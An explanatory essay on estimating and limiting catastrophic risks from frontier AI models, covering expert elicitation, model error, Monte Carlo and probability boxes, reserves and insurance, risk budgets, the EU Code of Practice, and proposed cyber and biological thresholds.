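In the Delphi method, a form of structured elicitation, experts give their estimates separately, see the others' answers and reasons without names, and then revise their own. This prevents the most senior expert from deciding the answer, but the group can still agree on a wrong one. Roger Cooke's method, another form, adds test questions whose answers the analyst knows or soon will. It then gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the right answers about as often as they claim, without being too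 wide to be useful.

For AI risks, the difficulty is finding suitable people and questions. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe thought that few experts know both a field such as cybercrime and the current state of AI. Professional forecasters could help, but nobody has shown that they can judge how much a model helps with one technical step of an attack. Some researchers have used language models in place of experts, which is cheap, and the models' answers have sometimes matched people's. But this method relies on AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems, and averaging the answers of many models would not remove the errors they share.

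Experiments can replace some of these judgements. Jackson and colleagues propose comparing parts of a risk model with trials in which novices attempt a task with or without an AI model. Suppose experts believe the AI model raises the success rate from 10% to 20%. With 100 people in each group, the measured difference would have a standard error of about five percentage points, so the trial could detect a large error in the experts' estimate but not a small one.

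Such trials can't confirm very low probabilities, for the same reason that tests can't confirm that ten safeguards almost never fail together. An expert who does well on questions about next month's cyberattacks may still be unable to tell a probability of 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 100,000.

### Parameters that go out of date

A well-calibrated estimate can become wrong by the end of the forecast period, and how soon this happens depends on the risk. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found no significant change in the size of IT cost overruns over the 13 years of their data, so an analyst could reasonably use an old record for next year's projects. American mortgage defaults also looked stable until house prices fell nationwide.

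The abilities of AI models change much faster. Suppose a developer expects one serious misuse incident a year at today's level of hacking ability, and that incidents rise in proportion to that ability. The expected number then depends heavily on how long the ability takes to double:

| Assumption about hacking ability | Expected incidents in one year | Expected incidents in two years |
|---|---|---|
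| Stays the same | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Doubles every eight months | 1.8 | 6.7 |
| Doubles every four months | 3.4 | 30.3 |

Mistaking a four-month doubling time for an eight-month one makes the estimate too low by a factor of about two over one year and 4.5 over two years. A shorter forecast reduces this error, although a developer signing a ten-year computing contract must look further ahead. The assumption that harm grows in proportion to ability is also doubtful. Defenders can use the same models to find and repair flaws, so incidents might rise more slowly than ability, or even fall. An analyst should treat the doubling time and its effect on harm as two separate uncertainties.

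Old data also become harder to interpret as AI spreads. To estimate how much cybercrime a new model adds, an analyst needs to know how much would occur without it. Jackson and colleagues point out that this baseline is disappearing, because attackers increasingly use AI in ways that nobody records.

They recommend keeping a list of the assumptions behind each number, with the evidence for each assumption and the analyst's confidence in it. Most workshop participants thought analysts should update their estimates when the evidence changes, not only on a fixed schedule. Possible triggers include a much more capable AI model, a new kind of attack or a surprising test result. By that standard, analysts would have had to immediately revise any estimate that assumed less hacking ability than OpenAI's tests of Astra showed in August 2026. Participants also doubted that the people who build and maintain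 risk models have the resources to keep up.

### When the model itself may be wrong

The calculation behind a very low estimate may contain a mistake, and the chance of that can be far higher than the estimate. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, express this with a formula. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument for the estimate is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

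A risk model supplies only P(X given A). Suppose it gives a risk of 1 in a million, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is seriously wrong, and the risk would be 1% in that case. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or about 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the chance of error. A safeguard that reduced the modelled risk to zero would still leave ten in a million, so after a certain point the developer gains more from checking the model than from improving the modelled result.

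A 1 in 1,000 chance of serious error is probably optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinised as closely as the best ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. They say an argument can fail because of an inadequate theory, an inadequate model built from that theory, or a mistake in the calculation. If the chances of these are 0.1%, 2% and 1%, for example, the argument has about a 3% chance of being flawed. Calculation errors are common even in important work. Hospitals get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, and audits have found errors in roughly 88% of spreadsheets in real use.

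The argument matters most for tiny probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies it to the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN. A physicist there had spoken of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the machine would create a disastrous black hole. Even if the reasoning had only a one in a billion chance of being wrong, and a disaster would then have a one in a billion chance, the total would be 10⁻¹⁸, or 10²² times the stated figure. That is still negligible, but it comes almost entirely from the chance of error. A small chance of error would barely change an estimated 10% risk of delay.

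Allowing for error will nearly always increase an estimate of one in a billion, because it has far more room to rise than to fall. Ord and colleagues accept the objection that a mistake could just as easily have made the estimate too high, but only for ordinary probabilities.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody knows how high the risk is if the model is wrong. If that risk were 1 in 10,000 instead of 1%, the total would be about 1.1 in a million, barely above the modelled 1 in a million. Many modelling errors are also harmless. The formula is therefore more useful for showing that an estimate of 1 in a million is unsupported than for calculating the correct one.

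A second argument that doesn't rely on the first can help. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1 in a million. Jackson and colleagues similarly favour building several models with different structures and comparing the results. But models fail together for the same reasons safeguards do. Two teams that use the same incident data, ask the same experts and overlook the same scenario will agree closely, but their agreement will be weak evidence that either is right.

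### Two-level simulation and probability boxes

An analyst who accepts that the inputs are uncertain can carry this doubt into the result. Two-level Monte Carlo simulation does so by keeping outcome uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty apart:

1. In the outer loop, the computer draws one possible set of parameters, such as the yearly chance of each risk.
2. In the inner loop, it holds those parameters fixed and simulates thousands of years, which gives one complete distribution of the total.
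3. It returns to the outer loop, draws a new set of parameters and repeats the process.

The result is a family of distributions like the curves Kaplan and Garrick proposed. Producing it can take a lot of computing, since 1,000 parameter sets with 10,000 runs each make ten million runs.

Take the register of 20 independent risks that each cost $50 million. Suppose that the chance of each risk is either 5% or 15%, that the same figure applies to all of them, and that the analyst considers both figures equally likely:

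| | P80 | P95 | Chance of losing $300 million or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| If each risk has a 5% chance | $100 million | $150 million | 0.03% |
| If each risk has a 15% chance | $200 million | $300 million | 6.7% |
| Both cases mixed into one distribution | $150 million | $250 million | 3.4% |

The mixed distribution is the right one for a manager who has to choose a reserve today and accepts the equal weights. But only the separate rows show that better information about the rate would move the P95 to either $150 million or $300 million, which makes that information worth a good deal of money.

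The equal weights are an assumption as well. If the analyst can defend the range from 5% to 15% but has no basis for weights within it, they can use a probability box, or p-box, instead of inventing weights. A p-box consists of two curves that enclose every distribution compatible with the stated ranges. For this register, it gives a P95 between $150 million and $300 million, and a chance of losing at least $300 million between 0.03% and 6.7%. Neither range implies that its middle is more likely than its ends.

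A p-box can also drop the assumption of independence, but it may then become too wide to use. If all 20 risks always happen together, a 5% chance of each gives a P95 of zero, because 95% of years have no losses, while a 15% chance gives a P95 of $1 billion.

Either method can also include uncertainty about the shape of the losses. The outer loop could use a triangular distribution in some rounds and a power law in others, and a box could enclose both. However, the analyst has to think of the alternatives first, and overconfident experts will give parameter ranges that are too narrow, just as they do for costs. Neither method can account for an outcome that nobody listed. Suppose the register lacks a 21st risk, with a 6% chance of costing $1 billion. The true P95 is then at least $1 billion, although the upper limit from the box built on independent risks was $300 million.

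## Whether a simulated total should set limits or reserves

How much an error like that matters depends on what the total is for. A developer might use it to decide how much cash to hold, which safety measures to choose, or whether to train or release a model. A total that is good enough for setting cash reserves can be useless for deciding whether to train or release a model.

### Reserves and insurance

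Suppose each dollar in reserve costs a developer 10 cents a year in lost returns, and each dollar of shortfall costs 50 cents because emergency funding is expensive. An extra dollar is worth holding only if the chance of needing it is more than 20%, so the developer should hold the P80. If a shortfall would force it to abandon a training run, at a cost of $2 for each missing dollar, it should hold the P95. By the same reasoning, NASA's 70% level makes sense if being a dollar short costs about three times as much as setting a dollar aside.

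A reserve only requires the simulated total to be accurate near the chosen quantile. In the stress test of the 20-risk register, a reserve set at the P80 remained adequate under every assumption about dependence, but one set at the P95 did not. Experience can also correct a P80. If losses exceed it in four years out of five, it is almost certainly too low, because the chance of this happening with a correct P80 is less than 1% if the years are independent.

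Insurance can replace part of a reserve, but insurers also have trouble covering losses that occur together. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 clients, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $10 million through a faulty AI model. Its claims average $100 million a year whether or not the losses are connected. If the losses are independent, claims stay at or below $190 million in 99.5% of years. But if all the clients use the same model and one flaw affects them all, there is a 1% chance each year of $10 billion in claims. To cover its claims in 99.5% of years, the insurer would then need about 50 times as much money.

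Insurers have offered special cover for AI losses and also excluded them from ordinary policies. In 2025 the start-up Armilla began selling policies, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, that pay out when an AI tool performs badly. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add optional exclusions for generative AI, drafted by the data company Verisk, to general liability policies. Such an exclusion protects an insurer from many claims at once, but it also removes cover for isolated mistakes, which insurers could pool easily. Capping payouts for failures of any one AI model would be a narrower remedy. Before subtracting insurance from its simulated losses, a developer should check that the policy would pay in a year when many others were also claiming.

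### Comparing safety measures

A comparison of measures can still be right despite large errors if the errors affect every measure equally. If a risk model predicts twice the true number of attacks, it also doubles the estimated benefit of every measure that stops a fixed share of them, so their ranking stays the same. Jackson and colleagues argue that two models can disagree widely about annual damage and still be useful if they rank the measures in the same order.

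However, an error about dependence can reverse the ranking. Suppose a developer has two filters that each miss 10% of attacks, and can add either a third such filter or a network block that misses 20%. If all of them fail independently, the third filter is better, because 0.1% of attacks would get through with it and 0.2% with the block. But if 1% of attacks exploit a weakness that all the filters share and the block does not, 1.07% would get through with the third filter and only about 0.36% with the block. The block is better as long as the weakness affects more than about 1 attack in 800. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know the exact rate, and the developer could test whether it is above that threshold.

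### Numerical limits and risk budgets

A decision to train or release a model requires more, because the developer has to show that the risk is low in absolute terms. The main argument for stating the limit as a number is that developers already accept some level of risk, and outsiders can't see what it is. Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, warn that without a stated tolerance the risk can keep rising as models become more capable. They would prefer regulators to set the tolerance, as the Federal Aviation Administration does for American aircraft, at less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Until then, they want each developer to publish its own.

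Campos and colleagues suggest treating the risk tolerance as a budget that the developer divides among capabilities, such as coding, according to the dangers each one brings. Risk models then turn each share into two thresholds, one for the AI model's ability and one for the safeguards it needs. In their invented example, a model that scores 60% on a hacking benchmark needs a certain level of security to keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. A developer that can't reach the required level has to stop development until it can. They concede that such links between test scores and damage are still hard to establish.

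A developer can safely divide some risk budgets without knowing how the risks are connected. If it allows a 0.5% chance of catastrophe from cyberattacks, 0.3% from biological misuse and 0.2% from loss of control, the chance of at least one of these catastrophes can't exceed 1%. But a limit on the size of the damage can be broken even when every capability stays within its own limit. Suppose the overall limit is $500 million, and five capabilities each bring a 2% chance of $200 million in damage. None of them can reach $500 million alone. If they are independent, the chance that they reach it together is about 1 in 13,000. If one event sets off all five, there is a 2% chance of $1 billion in damage.

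A limit of this form also doesn't account for how bad the worst cases are. A 0.5% yearly chance of $500 billion in damage would satisfy it. A limit on expected harm would rule out that case, which averages $2.5 billion a year, but it would treat a certain loss of $5 million as equal to a 1% chance of losing $500 million. And a limit for each developer doesn't limit the public's total risk, since ten developers each allowed a 1% yearly risk could together create a yearly risk of almost 10%.

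It would also be very hard to check whether a developer had kept to a 1% limit. Ruling out a higher rate with 95% confidence would take a total of about 300 years of operation without a catastrophe across developers with the same level of risk.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

European rules call for risk modelling but don't require a simulated total. Developers of the most advanced models can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to Jackson and colleagues, signatories must model and estimate systemic risks with "state of the art" methods, which the Code doesn't define. In September 2026, the researchers still found no consensus on what those methods are.

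The Code is just as flexible about results. Ziosi and colleagues report that a developer may express a risk as a score, matrix or probability distribution, or in another adequate format. One developer could give a range of probabilities for a range of damage in euros, while another could rate the risk "moderate". Both would meet the requirement, but nobody could compare their estimates or add them up.

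The Code's drafters intended risk assessments to affect whether development continues. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) notes that the second draft, from December 2024, asked developers to state when they would not proceed because their safeguards couldn't keep risk below an unacceptable level. That wording calls for a limit but includes no method for measuring the risk.

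### A common threshold for cyberattacks

*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, July 2026) proposed a method for setting minimum thresholds that would apply to every developer. It illustrates how developers' thresholds differ with an example from April 2026. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5 "High" for cyber risk and added safeguards. Anthropic's Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the same simulated network attack but crossed no formal cyber threshold, because Anthropic's policy had none.

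Anterola and colleagues use expected harm as the common unit. For each way of attacking, j, they calculate

E[Hⱼ] = Nⱼ × Pⱼ × hⱼ

where Nⱼ is the expected number of attempts per year, Pⱼ the chance that an attempt succeeds, and hⱼ the average harm of a success. They do this with and without AI, take the difference, and add up the differences. A further factor adjusts for how the developer releases the model. It is 1 for public access over the internet, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher for open weights, which anybody can download and alter.

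Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview would cause $67.9 billion of additional harm a year. Restricted access would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to bring the harm below $1 billion. But most of the inputs are their own illustrative guesses, and they didn't run a Monte Carlo simulation to show the uncertainty. All the figures also scale with an estimate that cybercrime without AI costs $500 billion a year. That cost could be as low as $100 billion or as high as $1 trillion, which would put the additional harm anywhere from $13.6 billion to $136 billion.

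Their firmest conclusion is that the added harm from public access would exceed $1 billion. This holds whichever baseline is used, and even if AI helps defenders a great deal. If defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from phishing and other common attacks, $18.25 billion would remain, or $3.65 billion with the lowest baseline. These checks support the conclusion, but neither varies the assumed effect of AI on more sophisticated attacks.

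The $1 billion comes from a California law, SB 53, which defines a catastrophic risk partly by the damage from a single incident. The $67.9 billion is an annual average over many crimes, most of them small. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and use the legal figure only as a reference for scale.

The proposed threshold doesn't use the dollar figures. Its lowest level is a test in which the AI model must carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network with a fixed amount of computing. A model crosses the threshold if its completion rate is distinguishable from zero. GPT-5.5 completed two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview six, so both had already crossed it in April. Crossing it should lead to stronger safeguards, but the decision to release the model would need a separate assessment.

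A single success is always enough to meet this rule. Anterola and colleagues require the lower end of an exact confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero, to avoid relying on one lucky attempt, but one success in ten attempts already gives a lower end of about 0.25%. A model that completes 5% of attempts would therefore cross the threshold 40% of the time in a test of ten attempts, and over 99% of the time in a test of 100. Developers would need to agree on the number of attempts to have a common threshold.

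### Which results survive dependence

Adding the expected harm of different attacks is correct even if the attacks share causes, as long as the analyst counts each loss once. A loss could be counted twice when one attack leads to another, as when stolen passwords lead to a ransomware attack. Anterola and colleagues note that their model treats such pathways as separate.

Multiplying averages is less safe. Suppose attackers next year are equally likely to be weak or strong. Weak attackers make 1,000 attempts, succeed in 1% of them and cause $1 million of harm per success, or $10 million in total. Strong attackers make 3,000 attempts, succeed in 3% and cause $3 million per success, or $270 million in total. The expected harm is $140 million, but multiplying the average number of attempts, the average success rate and the average harm per success gives only $80 million.

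The same problem affects attacks with several stages. Suppose an attack has four stages, and half of attackers are skilled and have an 80% chance of passing each one, while the rest have a 20% chance. The average chance is 50% per stage, and multiplying it across the four stages gives a success rate of 6%. The true rate is 21%, with nearly all the successes coming from the skilled half. Multiplication gives the right answer if each stage's probability refers only to attackers who passed the earlier stages. These probabilities rise from 50% at the first stage to 68%, 76% and 79% at the later ones, because unskilled attackers drop out.

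Anterola and colleagues define their probabilities in this way, but say that their cyber model neglects correlation between stages and uses the same probabilities for attackers of different skill. Neglecting correlation has little effect on the $67.9 billion figure, because the multi-stage calculation is only an illustration. The success rate behind the main result for ransomware-type attacks comes from the simulated network, where the AI model has to complete the whole chain of stages.

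| Result | Does it depend on how the parts are connected? |
|---|---|
| Sum of the expected harms from different attacks | No, if each loss is counted once |
| Average attempts × average success rate × average harm | Yes, and it is too low if all three rise together |
| Chance of passing every stage | No, if each probability is conditional on passing the earlier stages |
| Chance that at least one of several routes works | Yes, and assuming independence makes it too high if the routes tend to fail together |
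| P95 of the total, or the chance of losing more than $1 billion | Yes |

Expected harm is therefore a sensible unit for comparing developers' thresholds, because much of the calculation can be set up so that errors about dependence don't affect it. But expected harm doesn't measure how likely a catastrophe is, so a limit on catastrophes has to use one of the quantities in the last row.

### Why there is no number for biological risk

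Anterola and colleagues applied the same formula to biological weapons and concluded that the evidence was too thin to set a numerical limit. For cybercrime, analysts can check their estimates against breach reports and other records. Sophisticated biological attacks are so rare that nobody has observed how often they are attempted, how often they succeed or how much harm they do, so the probabilities experts give for each stage can't be tested against outcomes.

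Their biological model handles correlation better in principle, because its probabilities are conditional and differ by the attacker's skill. They admit that experts' answers may still not capture how success at one stage predicts success at the next. They also allow for several routes through some stages, using a formula that treats the routes as independent. Two routes that each work 30% of the time then give a 51% chance of success, but if the same obstacle blocks both, the chance could be as low as 30%.

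The available measurements don't fill the gap. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 raised participants' scores on a biological planning task to 1.82 times those of people without it. Opus 4.5 raised them to 1.97 times, just short of the 2 times that Anthropic had set in advance as a warning sign. The next model, Opus 4.6, seemed slightly less helpful. Anterola and colleagues point out that the trials were small and came without confidence intervals, so the rise and the fall may not be real. Even a reliable ratio of 2 would not give a total, because the probability being doubled is unknown.

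They specify what a future limit would need, most importantly estimates of how much AI helps at the hardest stages. They refuse to invent a number in the meantime, which makes the rest of the proposal more credible. But if a developer left biological risk out of its simulated total for the same reason, it would in effect be counting that risk as zero.

### Lower bounds and models that disagree

The September 2026 report by Jackson and colleagues, based on a workshop with 22 experts, gives the most detailed case against relying on one number. Most current risk models assume that their parameters are independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

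Jackson and colleagues also warn that modelling such connections can add so much uncertainty that it defeats the purpose. The warning is fair for correlations that nobody can estimate. But in the 20-risk register, the P95 of $200 million looked precise only because the analyst had assumed independence. Varying the dependence widened the range to $650 million, but that uncertainty already existed. An analyst can reasonably leave out a connection if it wouldn't change the decision, but not just because including it makes the answer look worse.

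Many workshop participants saw current totals as closer to lower bounds, and a lower bound can justify stopping a release but not approving one. If the listed scenarios alone exceed the limit, adding the missing ones can't bring the total back under it, but if they fall below the limit, the missing ones might make up the difference. A total above the limit can justify stopping a release only if the estimates for the listed scenarios are not too high.

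Jackson and colleagues therefore expect different decisions to need different models. A model used to check a limit should use cautious, upper-end assumptions, while one used to rank safety measures has to represent causes well. For a single question, they suggest averaging the results of several models, as weather forecasters do. But forecasters can weight each model by its past accuracy. AI risk models have no such record, as the report explains, so any weights would be guesses. Showing the separate results and identifying which assumptions make them differ would be more informative.

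### Bands, margins and doing without numbers

Wisakanto and colleagues propose coarse bands for probability and severity, such as orders of magnitude, because there is too little data for precise figures. Assessors document their evidence and assumptions, and look for pairs of abilities that are more dangerous together than apart. The method is designed to cover many risks roughly rather than a few precisely, which suits a developer whose biggest danger may be something it hasn't listed.

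Bands avoid false precision about single risks, but they become very wide when added up. If ten catastrophes each have a probability between 0.1% and 1%, the chance of at least one is anywhere from 0.1% to 10%, depending on the true probabilities and on how the catastrophes are connected. That range is too wide to show whether a developer meets a 1% limit. Bands work best when the risk is far from the limit, since a risk between 10% and 100% exceeds a 1% limit whatever its exact value.

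Raman and colleagues accept that estimates for rare catastrophes may give a very broad range instead of a clear line. They recommend a margin of safety and thresholds that are "good, not perfect". For example, if an estimate could be too low by a factor of ten, a developer with a 1% limit would have to show an estimate of 0.1% or less. This is sensible when the size of the possible error is known, but otherwise people will disagree about how large the margin should be instead of how large the risk is.

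The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further, arguing in a 2024 essay that estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to inform policy at all. There are no similar past events to count and no accepted theory from which to derive a figure, and forecasters who do well on ordinary questions haven't shown that they can judge such rare events. The objection is strong against a release limit that relies on a tiny simulated probability, but much weaker against a reserve for delays or lawsuits, because a developer can compare those estimates with what happens.

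A regulator that accepts the objection can still set limits on things it can observe. One example is the simulated network attack, which anyone with access to the model can repeat without having to agree on the probability of a catastrophe. But deciding which safeguards a model needs once it passes the test still involves a judgement about risk, even if nobody writes down a number.
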